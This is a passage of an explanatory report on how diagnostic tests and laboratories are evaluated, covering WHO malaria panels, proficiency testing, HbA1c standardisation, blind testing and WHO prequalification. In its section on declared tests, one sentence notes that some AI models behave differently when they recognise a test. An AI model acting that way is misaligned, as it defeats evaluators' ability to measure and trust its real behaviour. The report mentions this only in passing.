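Products that went through compulsory retesting did not, as a group, improve at detecting malaria, although their false positive rate fell slightly. From the fifth round, WHO required manufacturers to resubmit each product within five years or lose its place in the published results. Over four rounds, 98 products were due and only 19 were resubmitted, including two of the 27 due in the last round. The *P. falciparum* scores of the 19 fell by a median of 6.8 points. The kits had not necessarily deteriorated, because several had started above 95%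 and had little room to rise. Twelve of the 19 met all the criteria both times.

It is unclear what happened to the other 79. Some manufacturers discontinued products after repeated low scores, but others may have replaced a good kit with a newer model. WHO's *Malaria rapid diagnostic test performance* (2018) warns that a product's removal from the list does not indicate how well it works. The final figure of 79.4% therefore describes only the 34 kits that manufacturers chose to enter and that passed the first stage. The share among all kits on sale could have been lower. This may not matter much to a health ministry, which just needs a reliable list of good kits, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether publishing scores makes products better. The voluntary retests are the best evidence on that question, but they have no comparison group to show how much the kits would have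 improved anyway.

In 2010, WHO recommended that clinics test every suspected case of malaria before treating it, partly because the programme's first round had identified some reliable kits. *Ten Years of Universal Testing* (Aidoo and Incardona, 2021) reports that the share of suspected cases tested in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 36% in 2010 to more than 84% in 2018.

### Parasites without HRP2

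Throughout these rounds, the main panel could not show whether a kit would miss *P. falciparum* parasites that had lost the gene for HRP2. The organisers had checked that every *P. falciparum* sample carried the gene, as Gatton and colleagues describe, which made the panel a fair test of how little HRP2 a kit could detect. But parasites without the gene produce no HRP2, and a kit that detects only this protein can miss them however many there are in the blood. Such a kit could have had a perfect score and still missed most infections in a region where these parasites were common.

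Scientists first found malaria parasites without the gene for HRP2 in Peru, and by 2012 the missing gene was already affecting diagnosis there. In *Rapid Diagnostic Tests for Malaria Diagnosis in the Peruvian Amazon*, Maltha, Gamboa and colleagues (2012) tried 13 kits on 179 samples from malaria patients and found that the kits that relied on HRP2 were less sensitive for *P. falciparum*. The last round of the WHO panel included six samples from Peru, but all six had the gene.

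WHO corrected the omission in the eighth and final round, which ran from 2016 to 2018, by adding a separate panel of 40 samples without the HRP2 gene. Seven came from patients in Peru, and the other 33 were dilutions of three strains grown in the laboratory. The results appear in *Impact of Plasmodium falciparum gene deletions on malaria rapid diagnostic test performance* (Gatton, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020). Some of the parasites still made HRP3, a similar protein that antibodies against HRP2 can catch by accident, so the study divided the samples into two groups. The table gives the percentage of positive tests for the median kit of each type:

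| What the kit uses to detect *P. falciparum* | Normal parasites | No HRP2, but HRP3 present | Neither protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRP2 only (4 kits) | 96.0% | 69.9% | 6.3% |
| HRP2, with a second line for other species (17 kits) | 92.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| The *P. falciparum* form of LDH, with or without HRP2 (9 kits) | 93.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| A form of LDH shared by all species (2 kits) | 99.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% |

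The four types of kit perform similarly on normal parasites, so the main panel gave buyers no reason to prefer one type over another. On parasites with neither protein, most of the HRP2 kits detected almost nothing. The nine kits in the third row, which should have been a safe alternative, varied widely, and the weakest was positive in only 13.9% of tests on these parasites. Some of them probably did well on normal samples because they also detected HRP2. The nine kits did much better with heavier infections. At 2,000 parasites per microlitre, eight of them detected all seven Peruvian samples. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 40 samples came from only ten different parasites, but a fall from 92.5% to zero leaves little doubt about the main finding.

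By then the market depended heavily on HRP2. Of the 89 kits for *P. falciparum* that had gone through the programme in the previous five years, 78 detected it only through HRP2. *Prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum lacking histidine-rich proteins 2 and 3* attributes this to HRP2 kits being generally more sensitive and able to withstand heat better. But the programme may have added to the dependence. Kits scored higher if they could detect light infections, all the samples contained HRP2, and public buyers used the scores to choose kits.

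The consequences were worst in the Horn of Africa. At two hospitals in Eritrea, up to 80% of patients with symptoms had parasites that lacked one or both of the genes. Yet Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2019 that public buyers had purchased an estimated 1.3 billion tests with no verified large-scale failure of a recommended product. Both statements can be true because the kits still worked as designed after the parasites had changed.

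Better alternatives took years to arrive. In 2020, only two prequalified kits could detect *P. falciparum* without relying on HRP2. On 14 April 2026, WHO announced that it had prequalified three more for countries where parasites are missing HRP2 genes (*A significant milestone in the fight against malaria*, 2026). The new kits detect the *P. falciparum* form of LDH. WHO (2026) advises countries to switch to them once missing HRP2 genes cause more than 5% of cases to go undetected. By April 2026, WHO had also moved the laboratory evaluation of malaria kits into prequalification.

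### Two panels for COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators had to decide on new tests before anyone had compared them. Between February and mid-May 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 59 tests for the virus's genetic material based on results from artificial samples. Developers had made these samples from different viral materials, so their tests' limits of detection could not be reliably compared. The FDA then sent developers a common panel of five tubes, described in its *SARS-CoV-2 Reference Panel Comparative Data*. The first tube contained inactivated virus at a known concentration, which the developer diluted to find its test's limit of detection. The other four were blind samples, which the developer used to confirm the result and to check that its test did not react to MERS, a related virus.

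For swabs stored in liquid, the detection limits published in late 2020 ran from 180 to 600,000 units per millilitre. The least sensitive test needed over 3,000 times as much virus as the most sensitive ones, and the FDA had authorised them all. Small differences in the ranking mean less. Many results fall on a few values, such as 1,800, 5,400 and 18,000, because of the way developers diluted the samples, so a test listed at 5,400 might be hardly any better than one at 6,000. How much a higher limit matters to patients depends on how much virus they carry. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, cites a study that linked a tenfold increase in the limit to a 13% rise in false negatives.

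The FDA's approach was quick and could cover nearly 200 tests, but it relied on developers to test their own products. Some never returned data, so the FDA listed them by name without reporting how their tests performed. The panel also had the same kind of gap as the malaria panel, because it contained only one strain of the virus and none of the mutations that had appeared since.

In Germany, government scientists and partner laboratories did the testing themselves. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut led a comparison of 122 rapid kits that detect the virus's proteins. At the time, manufacturers could certify most such kits for the European market on their own, and nearly all claimed a sensitivity above 90%. Scheiblauer and colleagues tested the kits on 50 samples, each pooled from the swabs of up to ten infected people. To pass, a kit had to detect at least 75% of the 17 or 18 samples with the most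 virus, which had roughly a million or more copies of its genetic material per millilitre. People with this much virus are the most likely to infect others.

Ninety-six kits passed and 26 failed, even though the laboratories counted doubtful lines as positive. The manufacturers' claims may have come from small studies or from samples with unusually large amounts of virus. The health system stopped paying for the kits that failed, so the result had immediate consequences, as the malaria results had under the donors' rules.

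The kits that passed varied widely in quality. Among the 23 samples with the next-highest amounts of virus, four of these kits detected 22, while two others detected none. The list of approved kits did not show this difference, but the published results gave separate figures for each group of samples. The threshold for passing was partly a practical choice. The scientists kept it because it fitted what they knew about infectiousness and because it had separated stronger kits from weaker ones early in the work.

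The German evaluation also had limits. It tested only one batch of each kit, where the malaria programme had tested two. It measured only sensitivity, and the authorities relied on the manufacturers' studies for specificity. By the end the samples had almost run out, so the institute prepared a new set with similar properties and calibrated it against the old one before testing more kits.

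## How do laboratories check that they are testing correctly?

A kit that scored well on WHO's panel can still give wrong results in a clinic that stores it badly or mixes up samples. Proficiency testing can catch such mistakes in ordinary laboratories.

Suppose an organiser wants to check how well 200 laboratories measure glucose in blood. Its staff prepare one large batch, mix it thoroughly and divide it into several hundred tubes. They pick some tubes at random, often ten, and measure each twice to see whether the glucose level differs between tubes, because a laboratory should not fail for receiving a tube unlike the others. They also keep a few tubes warm for several days to find out whether a slow delivery would change the glucose level.

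The tubes carry codes instead of descriptions. Laboratories might still compare results, so an organiser can change the order of the codes. *Multicenter External Quality Assessment Program for PCR Detection of Mycobacterium ulcerans* describes a scheme for Buruli ulcer, a disease that destroys the skin, in which two WHO collaborating centres changed the order for each panel they sent out, so tube 3 could be positive in one country and negative in another. The centres also asked each laboratory which methods it used, making it easier to trace a wrong result to its cause.

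After the deadline, the organiser settles on the correct value, scores the results and sends each laboratory a report. A laboratory that did badly has to find out why. If it tests the leftover sample again and gets the right answer, someone may have typed the first result wrongly. If the answer is still wrong, the instrument or its calibration may be at fault, and patients tested in the same weeks may have received wrong results too. For most tests that US law regulates, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and has to get at least four right each time. One that fails two rounds out of three may have to stop offering the test.

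### Scoring a result

When the result is a number, organisers usually convert it to a z-score:

z = (result − assigned value) ÷ accepted standard deviation

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the accepted standard deviation sets how much disagreement is normal. If the assigned value for glucose is 100 milligrams per decilitre, the accepted standard deviation is 5, and a laboratory reports 112, then z = (112 − 100) ÷ 5 = 2.4. The usual limits are 2 and 3:

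| z-score, ignoring any minus sign | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Satisfactory |
| Between 2 and 3 | Warning: the laboratory should look for a cause |
| 3 or more | Unsatisfactory: the laboratory should take action |

These limits come from the bell curve. If every laboratory were competent and the results spread out as expected, about 95% of scores would lie between −2 and 2, and 99.7% between −3 and 3. Among 1,000 competent laboratories, about 43 would get a warning and about three would fail by chance. A single score of 2.4 is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but the same score in three consecutive rounds would be strong evidence that the laboratory's results are too high.

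The score depends as much on the accepted standard deviation as on the laboratory's error. With a deviation of 8 instead of 5, the same result of 112 would score 1.5 and pass. An organiser can base the deviation on how accurate the test needs to be for patients, or calculate it from the spread of results in that round. The second choice is risky because if many laboratories did badly, the spread would be large and passing would be easier.

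ISO/IEC 17043 is one of two international standards that guide organisers on these matters. According to the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2023), it sets requirements for organisers' competence, impartiality and consistent operation, and regulators and accreditation bodies can use it to decide which organisers to recognise. *Technical Bulletin ISO IEC 17043 2023 publication and transition* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains that the latest edition holds organisers to the same rules as testing laboratories when they check that their samples are uniform and stable. Accredited organisers had until 31 May 2026 to move to it, according to ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023).

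ISO 13528 covers the statistics. Its usual criterion for uniform samples is that the standard deviation between tubes should be no more than 0.3 times the one used for scoring, a limit that would be 1.5 in the glucose example. ISO (2022) also includes guidance on removing obvious blunders and describes five ways to set the assigned value. An organiser can calculate it from the ingredients, take it from a certified reference material, have one laboratory measure it, use the consensus of expert laboratories, or use the consensus of all the participants.

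### When most laboratories are wrong

A consensus value calculated from participants' results is cheap and needs no expert laboratory. Organisers calculate it with methods, such as the median, that a few extreme results cannot distort. If four laboratories report 98, 99, 100 and 101, and a fifth reports 1,000 because it misplaced a decimal point, the mean is about 280 but the median is still 100.

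A median gives no protection against an error that most participants share. For example, a 2026 survey checked laboratories' HbA1c tests. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached, and it reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) gives the reference value of one sample as 8.01%. The 205 laboratories that used the Tosoh G8 analyser reported 8.35% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If one of them had reported 8.60%, its z-score relative to other users of the same analyser would have been about 1.8, which is satisfactory. But its result would have been 7.4% above the reference value, outside the survey's limit of 6%.

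Organisers often compare a laboratory only with its peer group, the other laboratories that use the same method, because processed samples may not be commutable. A method that is accurate on fresh blood can give an odd result on a freeze-dried sample, and without peer groups the laboratory would be blamed for it. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body that runs the HbA1c survey, still uses peer groups for the survey's international version, which relies on freeze-dried material. Peer-group comparison can show whether a laboratory runs a method as well as its other users do, but not whether the method itself is right.

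Consensus can also hide a weakness that many laboratories share. A WHO scheme for laboratories that track bacterial infections did not score a question if fewer than 80% of participants worldwide answered it correctly. This rule protects laboratories from a faulty sample or an unfair question. But *Evaluation of Laboratories Supporting Invasive Bacterial Vaccine-Preventable Disease (IB-VPD) Surveillance* reports that it removed the same task, recognising the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* under a microscope, in 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2019. The scores for those years therefore left out a task that laboratories probably needed to practise.

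### From comparing methods to checking laboratories

In the 1920s, while trying to agree on common units for serums, the League of Nations also compared blood tests for syphilis. Doctors relied on the Wassermann test, which was complicated and done differently in different laboratories. *Internationale Serumkonferenz in Kopenhagen*, a German report from the time, describes meetings of experts in London in December 1921 and in Paris in November 1922. In Paris, a group chaired by Jules Bordet and August von Wassermann, whose work had led to the test, asked several institutes to compare it with newer flocculation tests, in which a positive sample forms visible clumps. The laboratory conference that followed in Copenhagen in late 1923 led to a report in three languages, the League of Nations Health Organisation's *Investigations sur le sérodiagnostic de la syphilis* (1924).

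Thirty-seven representatives from 19 countries attended a second conference in Copenhagen in 1928. A third took place in Montevideo in September 1930, and its proceedings appeared in the League of Nations Health Organisation's *Report of the Laboratory Conference on the Serodiagnosis of Syphilis* (1931). At both conferences, a flocculation test developed by the American bacteriologist Reuben Kahn did better than the best versions of the Wassermann test. It was also cheaper and had fewer steps that could go wrong. The delegates in 1928 warned that even the improved tests could miss an infection. *The Evaluation of Serodiagnostic Tests for Syphilis in the United States* (Cumming, Hazen and colleagues, 1935) describes a similar comparison, sponsored by the Public Health Service, of methods that American scientists had developed.

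These exercises compared methods in the hands of specialists, much as WHO's malaria programme later compared kits in one expert laboratory, so they revealed little about the work of an ordinary hospital. In 1947 two American doctors, W. P. Belk and F. W. Sunderman, published *A survey of the accuracy of chemical analyses in clinical laboratories*. They had sent samples to 59 hospital laboratories in Pennsylvania and asked for common measurements such as glucose, urea and haemoglobin. Most of the results had larger errors than the two men thought acceptable. The survey led to regular checks, and by the end of the decade the College of American Pathologists (CAP), now the largest organiser of proficiency testing in the world, had begun its own.

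### Fifteen years of HbA1c results

The best record of improvement comes from HbA1c testing. In 1993 a nine-year American trial showed that people with diabetes who kept their HbA1c low were less likely to develop complications such as eye and kidney damage. Doctors could then set patients a target, but a laboratory's results might not be comparable with the trial's. At the time, only about half of the laboratories in a US survey reported HbA1c or an equivalent measure, and the rest reported related quantities.

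The standardisation programme NGSP, originally the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, began work in 1996. NGSP's *Background* explains that researchers had first hoped to send every laboratory the same calibration sample, but this failed for several methods because the processed material was not commutable. NGSP instead built a network of reference laboratories tied to the method used in the trial. Manufacturers compare their results on fresh blood with the network's and correct their calibration before selling the test. Proficiency testing then shows whether the correction still works in ordinary laboratories.

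CAP used peer groups to grade laboratories until 2007, when it began grading them against the network's values. At first, a result passed if it was within 15% of the reference value, and 99% of laboratories passed. According to the steering committee minutes published by NGSP (2025), CAP cut the limit to 12% in 2008, 10% in 2009, 8% in 2010, 7% in 2011 and 6% in 2014. For a patient whose true HbA1c is 6.5%, the usual threshold for diabetes, a 15% limit accepts any result from about 5.5% to 7.5%, which runs from normal to clearly diabetic, while a 6% limit accepts results from about 6.1% to 6.9%.

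The variation between laboratories narrowed as the limit tightened. Rohlfing's figures below give the standard deviation of all laboratories' results as a percentage of their mean, with the range across the samples in each round:

| Survey round | CAP's limit | Variation between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| First of 2010 | 8% | 3.9–4.2% |
| Second of 2014 | 6% | 3.5–3.6% |
| Second of 2018 | 6% | 2.5–2.9% |
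| Second of 2022 | 6% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Second of 2026 | 6% | 2.5–2.7% |

If a patient's true HbA1c was 7%, about 95% of laboratories would have reported between 6.4% and 7.6% at the 2010 level of variation, and between 6.6% and 7.4% at the 2026 level. Nearly all of this improvement came before 2022, and the committee's chair has suggested that laboratories may have come as close to one another as they can. Most results still pass, even though the limit is less than half as wide as in 2007. In the latest round, between 96.8% and 98.8% of results were within the limit of 6% from the reference value, but only 69% of laboratories used methods that met the recommended variation of 2.5% or less on all five samples.

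It is hard to say how much of this is due to proficiency testing. Manufacturers recalibrated their methods and sold better instruments over the same years, and the survey has no comparison group. Laboratories also learn how to do well on proficiency tests. Westgard QC, an American company that trains laboratory staff, notes that failure rates fall with experience, but laboratories might simply be "teaching to the test".

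German results suggest that taking part in proficiency testing is not enough by itself to improve laboratories' results. *Quality assessment of glucose measurement with regard to epidemiology and clinical management* found that laboratories' HbA1c results moved closer together between 2015 and 2022 for two of three types of method, after the organiser had switched to commutable whole-blood samples. Glucose results did not move closer together, though laboratories may have had less room to improve. The most plausible reading of the American record is that proficiency testing helped because it was part of a larger system, in which a reference value showed which methods were wrong, manufacturers could correct them, and a tighter limit gave laboratories a reason to buy the better ones.

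In 2019, US regulators proposed a legal limit of 10% for HbA1c, which would have forced CAP to loosen the grading it had tightened. Almost all of the 107 comments they received were objections. The regulators worried that stricter limits would reduce access to testing, and they settled on 8% from January 2025. According to NGSP (2026), CAP now grades laboratories at 8% where the law requires it, but the laboratories it accredits must still show that they meet 6% and record how they corrected any result outside that limit. Before the change, the limit a laboratory had to meet depended on which organiser it chose to pay. Medical Lab Management's *A Primer on 2024 CAP Chemistry Standards* reports that another American organiser had accepted results within 20%.

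### A fault that 55,000 patients paid for

England had reference values for HbA1c too, but some of its laboratories checked their results against the wrong benchmark. In July 2025 the British medicines regulator warned that an analyser made by Trinity Biotech was reading too high. Hospitals and organisers of proficiency testing had reported the problem (MHRA, *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210 HbA1c analyser*, 2025). Doctors had told some patients that they had diabetes, or were close to it, when they did not, and a recall followed (BBC News, *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*).

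One hospital, in Luton, had invited more than 11,000 people for another test by September 2024, and about three-quarters came. In Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), specialists from the health service and proficiency testing organisations judged the first result to be wrong in 45% of cases. For 21% of patients the diagnosis changed from diabetes to prediabetes, and for another 21% from prediabetes to normal.

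The specialists found that some laboratories had defined acceptable performance by the average of other users of the same method rather than by the reference value. When an analyser drifts upwards in every laboratory, that average rises too, so each laboratory still appears to agree with its peers. According to the specialists, very few laboratories had tracked the average of their own patients' results, a cheap check that could have caught the fault months earlier because that average would have risen as the analyser drifted.

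### Special care for test samples

Most laboratories know when a proficiency sample has arrived, because it comes with the organiser's packaging and form. This is called a declared test. In a blind test, the sample arrives disguised as a patient's, so the staff do not know they are being checked.

In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent blood with known amounts of lead to up to 42 certified American laboratories. They declared some of it as test samples and disguised the rest as specimens from invented patients. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was larger. Laboratories got 4.5% of the declared samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

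In the first phase of the study, 13 of the 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on declared and blind samples. Seven passed the declared test but would have failed the blind one, because fewer than 80% of their blind results were acceptable. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories made a special effort with declared samples, though they judged most of the differences too small to matter to patients. Special effort may not explain the whole gap, since the blind samples also went through ordinary reception and record-keeping, where staff can make other mistakes. Patients' samples go through the same steps, so the blind results are still the better guide to the results patients receive.

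A laboratory can improve its score without doing anything that looks like cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that test the organiser's sample several times and report the average, but test a patient's sample only once. Averaging four measurements halves the random error. Suppose a laboratory's single results have a standard deviation of 10, twice the accepted value of 5. About 32% of its single results would score above 2 or below −2, but only about 5% of its four-run averages would, the same as for a competent laboratory. Anecdotal reports also describe laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives. People often behave differently when they know they are being watched, and some AI models do too when they recognise a test.

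US rules forbid much of this. According to MediaLab, a training company, a laboratory must test proficiency samples alongside its normal patient samples and the same number of times. It must not discuss its results with other laboratories or send them the samples for analysis. Inspectors can look for shipping records that show samples were sent to another laboratory, but proving that a technician took extra care with a sample is much harder.

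Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, the law that governs American laboratories, a laboratory that intentionally refers a test sample to another laboratory can lose its certificate for at least a year, and its owners and operators can be banned from owning or running any laboratory for two years. The law originally made the loss of the certificate automatic, which penalized some laboratories whose staff had followed their usual routine of sending certain patients' samples elsewhere for confirmation. These staff broke the rule on referral by treating the test sample exactly like a patient's, as the rules otherwise require. Congress gave regulators more discretion in 2012, and they can now impose fines or training for less serious cases. They still reserve the harshest penalty for repeat offenders and for laboratories that report another laboratory's results as their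 own.

### Why blind testing is rare

A blind sample has to pass as a real patient's. For a hospital test, the organiser has to invent a patient, find a clinic willing to submit the sample, use that clinic's usual tubes and forms, and pay the laboratory's bill. Someone must also intercept the result before it has consequences. A high lead level, for example, can trigger a report to the health authorities. CAP's main HbA1c survey sends five samples to about 2,500 laboratories three times a year, or about 37,500 samples a year. Disguising them all would require thousands of cooperating clinics.

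Forensic laboratories have gone further than most hospitals in using blind tests. *Blind testing in firearms* recounts that the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind testing for them in 2009, partly because declared tests do not resemble normal casework and can be too easy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory introduced it for six kinds of work, including drugs, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first had to study how the police submit evidence to each section, so that the invented cases would look real. The laboratory still takes the declared tests that its accreditation requires. Its own quality staff prepare the blind cases, which is easier than using an outside organiser but means that the laboratory is checking itself.

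A declared test is still worth running, because a laboratory that cannot get the right answer when it is trying its hardest is unlikely to do better in routine work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such a test to a calibration check on an instrument, where failing undermines any claim to accuracy even though passing does not guarantee accurate work afterwards. Parsons and colleagues suggest occasionally adding a blind sample, which may discourage laboratories from giving the declared ones special treatment. An organiser could do this for a few laboratories at a time and concentrate on tests where a wrong result does the most harm.

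## How does WHO prequalification turn test results into decisions many countries use?

A health ministry choosing an HIV test needs to know how a kit scored on a panel, whether the factory can make it consistently, and whether nurses might misread the instructions. WHO's original test-kit programme judged kits on their performance. Its successor, prequalification, also examines quality and safety, much as a regulator would (WHO, 2025). A single assessment can serve dozens of countries, because UN agencies use it to decide what to buy and national regulators can use it to decide what to license.

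### From application to listing

Suppose a company has developed a rapid HIV kit. The company first has to check that WHO assesses this type of product. WHO chooses the types based on need, requests from countries and UN buyers, its own testing guidelines, and whether the products suit clinics with few resources. In its eligibility criteria, WHO (2025) also requires the applicant to be the original manufacturer, so a firm that sells another company's kit under its own brand cannot apply. The kit's design must also be final.

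The company then sends WHO an expression of interest, which is a form with supporting documents. Under WHO's (2025) performance evaluation procedure, the company has two chances to complete the form correctly. If WHO accepts the kit, the company signs a letter of agreement and receives the protocol the laboratory will follow.

Next, the company ships kits from at least two production lots to a laboratory that WHO has assessed and listed for performance evaluation. According to WHO's *Performance Evaluation*, the laboratory usually measures sensitivity, specificity, the smallest amount the kit can detect and differences between lots. It also judges how easy the kit is to use where there is little equipment. If the company claims different accuracy for different kinds of sample, such as blood and oral fluid, the laboratory fully evaluates the kit on one kind and does a smaller check on the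 others.

WHO compares the results with criteria it set in advance. If a kit fails, the company has to change the design and convince WHO that the new version deserves another evaluation. Without this rule, a poor kit with a one-in-five chance of passing would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. WHO applies the same rule when a company withdraws a kit because it is likely to fail.

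The company submits its own evidence in a product dossier. *Assessment of IVDs for Prequalification* (Braniff, 2021) lists what WHO expects for an HIV antibody test, including results from at least 400 samples with HIV-1, the most common type of the virus, and at least 1,000 samples for measuring specificity. If a kit detected all 400, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be as low as 99.1%. The samples must come from at least two regions, and the studies must cover more than one lot and a variety of intended users. The company also has to show how changes in temperature, sample volume and reading time affect the kit's performance. Outside experts review the dossier for WHO. If they find gaps, the company has two attempts to agree a plan for filling them, but it can amend the dossier only once.

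A kit can do well in the laboratory and still vary from month to month, so WHO also inspects the factory. The inspectors, usually a WHO employee and outside experts, check whether the company controls its manufacturing well enough to keep supplying a good product. WHO may instead review the report of an inspection by a regulator it trusts. The company has to correct the cause of each fault the inspectors find.

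In the last part, the labelling review, WHO checks that the instructions are clear, match the evidence in the dossier and suit the people who will use the kit. Small details in the instructions can affect accuracy, as the recommended waiting times for malaria kits did.

WHO makes its decision only when all of this is complete. If the kit succeeds, WHO lists it by name, product code and factory. The listing does not cover the same kit made at another of the company's factories, so WHO's *Prequalified In Vitro Diagnostics* advises UN buyers to accept kits only from the sites on the list. The company must correct critical faults before listing, but WHO may let it correct minor faults by a deadline afterward.

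### What happens after listing

A listing lasts only as long as the company keeps meeting WHO's conditions. By the end of each February, the company reports its production, sales and complaints for the previous year. It must also ask WHO before changing a component or a manufacturing process. WHO usually inspects the factory again every three to five years, or sooner if complaints or a regulator's action warrant it. When WHO publishes new technical requirements for a type of test, companies with listed kits have three years to meet them.

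If a serious problem appears, WHO can issue a public notice of concern, suspend the listing or remove the kit from the list. WHO publishes a separate list of removed diagnostics, but its length is a poor measure of how many kits have failed, because a company can withdraw a sound product for commercial reasons and WHO can remove a kit if the company has not paid its annual fee. A company that withdraws a kit from the list must still monitor it for as long as it remains on the market.

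Factory inspections and annual reports are better at finding some faults than others. For example, WHO-recommended malaria kits that relied on HRP2 later failed in the field because the parasites had changed. Researchers found the problem by studying patients' blood. A factory inspection would not have found it, because the kits were still being made as designed.

Users are more likely to notice a fault in a device itself, as hospitals in England did with the HbA1c analyser that read too high. WHO therefore requires companies to collect complaints and to search scientific journals and other sources for reports of problems. When WHO learns of an incident, it reviews the company's investigation and can inspect the factory to confirm that the company has corrected the cause. This leaves much of the work of finding and investigating faults to the company, which may have a commercial reason to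 play a problem down, and to clinics, which may never discover that a result was wrong.

### The reform of 1 January 2026

Until the end of 2025, the laboratory evaluation was one of four parts of prequalification, along with the dossier, the inspection and the labelling review. It is now a separate procedure, and for many products WHO considers an application for prequalification only after it has accepted the kit for evaluation. WHO said it made the change because applications were growing in number and variety, and because it wanted to give manufacturers more predictable timetables. Kits that WHO accepted for assessment before the end of 2025 continue under the old procedure.

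In a 2024 consultation, WHO proposed that a kit should pass the laboratory evaluation before its manufacturer could apply for prequalification. The final rules let the manufacturer go through both procedures at the same time once WHO has accepted the kit for evaluation. This is faster, but the manufacturer may pay for a full assessment of a kit that then fails in the laboratory. If it waits for the laboratory results, it must apply within 60 days of the final report.

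WHO decided which products need an evaluation by considering the risk from a wrong result and whether an evaluation was practical. Its lists of 15 December 2025 include:

| Evaluation required | Evaluation not required |
|---|---|
| Rapid tests for HIV, hepatitis B, hepatitis C, malaria and syphilis | Tests that measure the amount of HIV or hepatitis B virus |
| Laboratory antibody tests for HIV and hepatitis C | COVID-19 tests |
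| Genetic tests for diagnosing HIV in infants | Genetic tests for human papillomavirus (HPV) |
| Genetic tests for tuberculosis in sputum | Devices for measuring blood glucose, HbA1c or haemoglobin near the patient |

For the highest-risk products, the laboratory checks both the kit's technical properties and its accuracy on patients' samples. Other products on the left of the table need only the technical check. Manufacturers of exempt products must still submit a thorough dossier that includes independent data. For HPV tests, WHO accepts independent studies that meet published criteria, so it can use existing evidence instead of commissioning its own evaluation.

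The reform also let WHO make wider use of other regulators' work. If a recognised regulator has already examined a kit closely, WHO can give it an abridged assessment, and the company submits a shorter dossier. WHO recognises regulators in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as the private bodies that certify devices for the European Union. It still inspects the factory, reviews the labelling and, where required, has the kit evaluated, because a kit that works well in a hospital in Toronto may do worse in a hot rural clinic.

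### Who pays and who controls the results

The manufacturer pays for the laboratory evaluation, which creates an obvious risk that the laboratory will try to please it. WHO allows the manufacturer to choose between two arrangements, though for some products and laboratories only Option B is available:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the laboratory | The manufacturer, from WHO's list | WHO |
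| Who pays the laboratory | The manufacturer | WHO, using the manufacturer's money |
| Charge for WHO's coordination | None | 13% of the cost of the evaluation |
| Who receives the results from the laboratory | WHO only | WHO only |
| Who owns the results | WHO | WHO |

WHO (2025) sets no standard price for an evaluation, and the cost depends on the length and complexity of the work. If a laboratory charged a hypothetical $50,000, the company would pay the laboratory that amount under Option A, or pay WHO $56,500 under Option B. Under either option, the company must pay before the evaluation begins and cannot get a refund, so it cannot withhold payment if the results are bad.

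WHO also controls how the laboratory does the work and reports it. The laboratory must follow WHO's protocol, enter its data in WHO's spreadsheet and send the data and a draft report directly to WHO. It may not give the data or the draft to the manufacturer during or after the evaluation. WHO reviews the draft, then shows it to the manufacturer, which has 30 days to comment. WHO considers the comments but writes the final report itself.

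Before the evaluation starts, the scientists in charge at the laboratory must declare any interest that could affect their judgement, or appear to. If WHO thinks an interest is significant, another laboratory must do the evaluation. The manufacturer must not do anything that could look like an attempt to influence the results. If it does, WHO can end the evaluation.

Before the reform, under the equivalent of Option B, WHO paid the laboratory once the manufacturer had paid the ordinary prequalification fee. Now the manufacturer pays the full cost. The new rules also remove an opportunity for manufacturers to influence the laboratory. Under the old equivalent of Option A, the laboratory sent its data to both WHO and the manufacturer, so a company could have seen poor results before WHO had reviewed them, and might have pressed the laboratory to repeat a test or explain the results away.

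The laboratories that evaluate the tests have to qualify too. *The assessment process for listing of Performance Evaluation Laboratories* (WHO, 2023) describes how WHO first reviews a laboratory's documents and then visits it to check its work against international standards for testing. A listed laboratory must report to WHO every year and undergo further audits. WHO has encouraged new laboratories to begin with evaluations that WHO commissions, so that they gain experience before working directly for manufacturers. WHO's *List of Performance Evaluating Laboratories* (2023) includes the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, for HIV and syphilis tests.

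These rules make it difficult for a manufacturer to hide or rewrite a result, but under Option A the manufacturer still chooses the laboratory. It could pick one it expects to be lenient, for instance about whether a faint line counts as positive, and the laboratory might be lenient to win the company's next contract. A fixed protocol limits this discretion but doesn't remove it. WHO could check for leniency by comparing pass rates across laboratories or by sending a few kits to a second laboratory.

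WHO's control over publication is a larger weakness for buyers. WHO publishes a summary of the results when a kit passes the evaluation, but if a kit fails, it may publish the results or a warning and does not have to. It can also take down the summary for a kit that passed if the company later withdraws the kit from prequalification or WHO removes it from the list. In the 2024 consultation, WHO proposed publishing a summary whatever the outcome, but it dropped this requirement from the final rules.

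A ministry that cannot find a kit on the list may not know whether it failed or whether WHO never assessed it. WHO warns that a product's absence from the list does not mean it would fail. It publishes the names of kits under evaluation and the status of each application, which gives buyers some information. Companies might be less willing to apply if every failure became public, although WHO's malaria programme named the kits that did badly and still attracted many manufacturers, probably because of donors' purchasing rules.

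A company that thinks WHO has treated it unfairly can complain to the director of the responsible department and then to WHO's Director-General, whose decision is final. WHO also has legal immunities as a UN agency. These arrangements protect it from manufacturers that might sue to overturn an unfavorable result, but they leave a company with little recourse outside WHO if the result was wrong.

### Why buyers and regulators use the list

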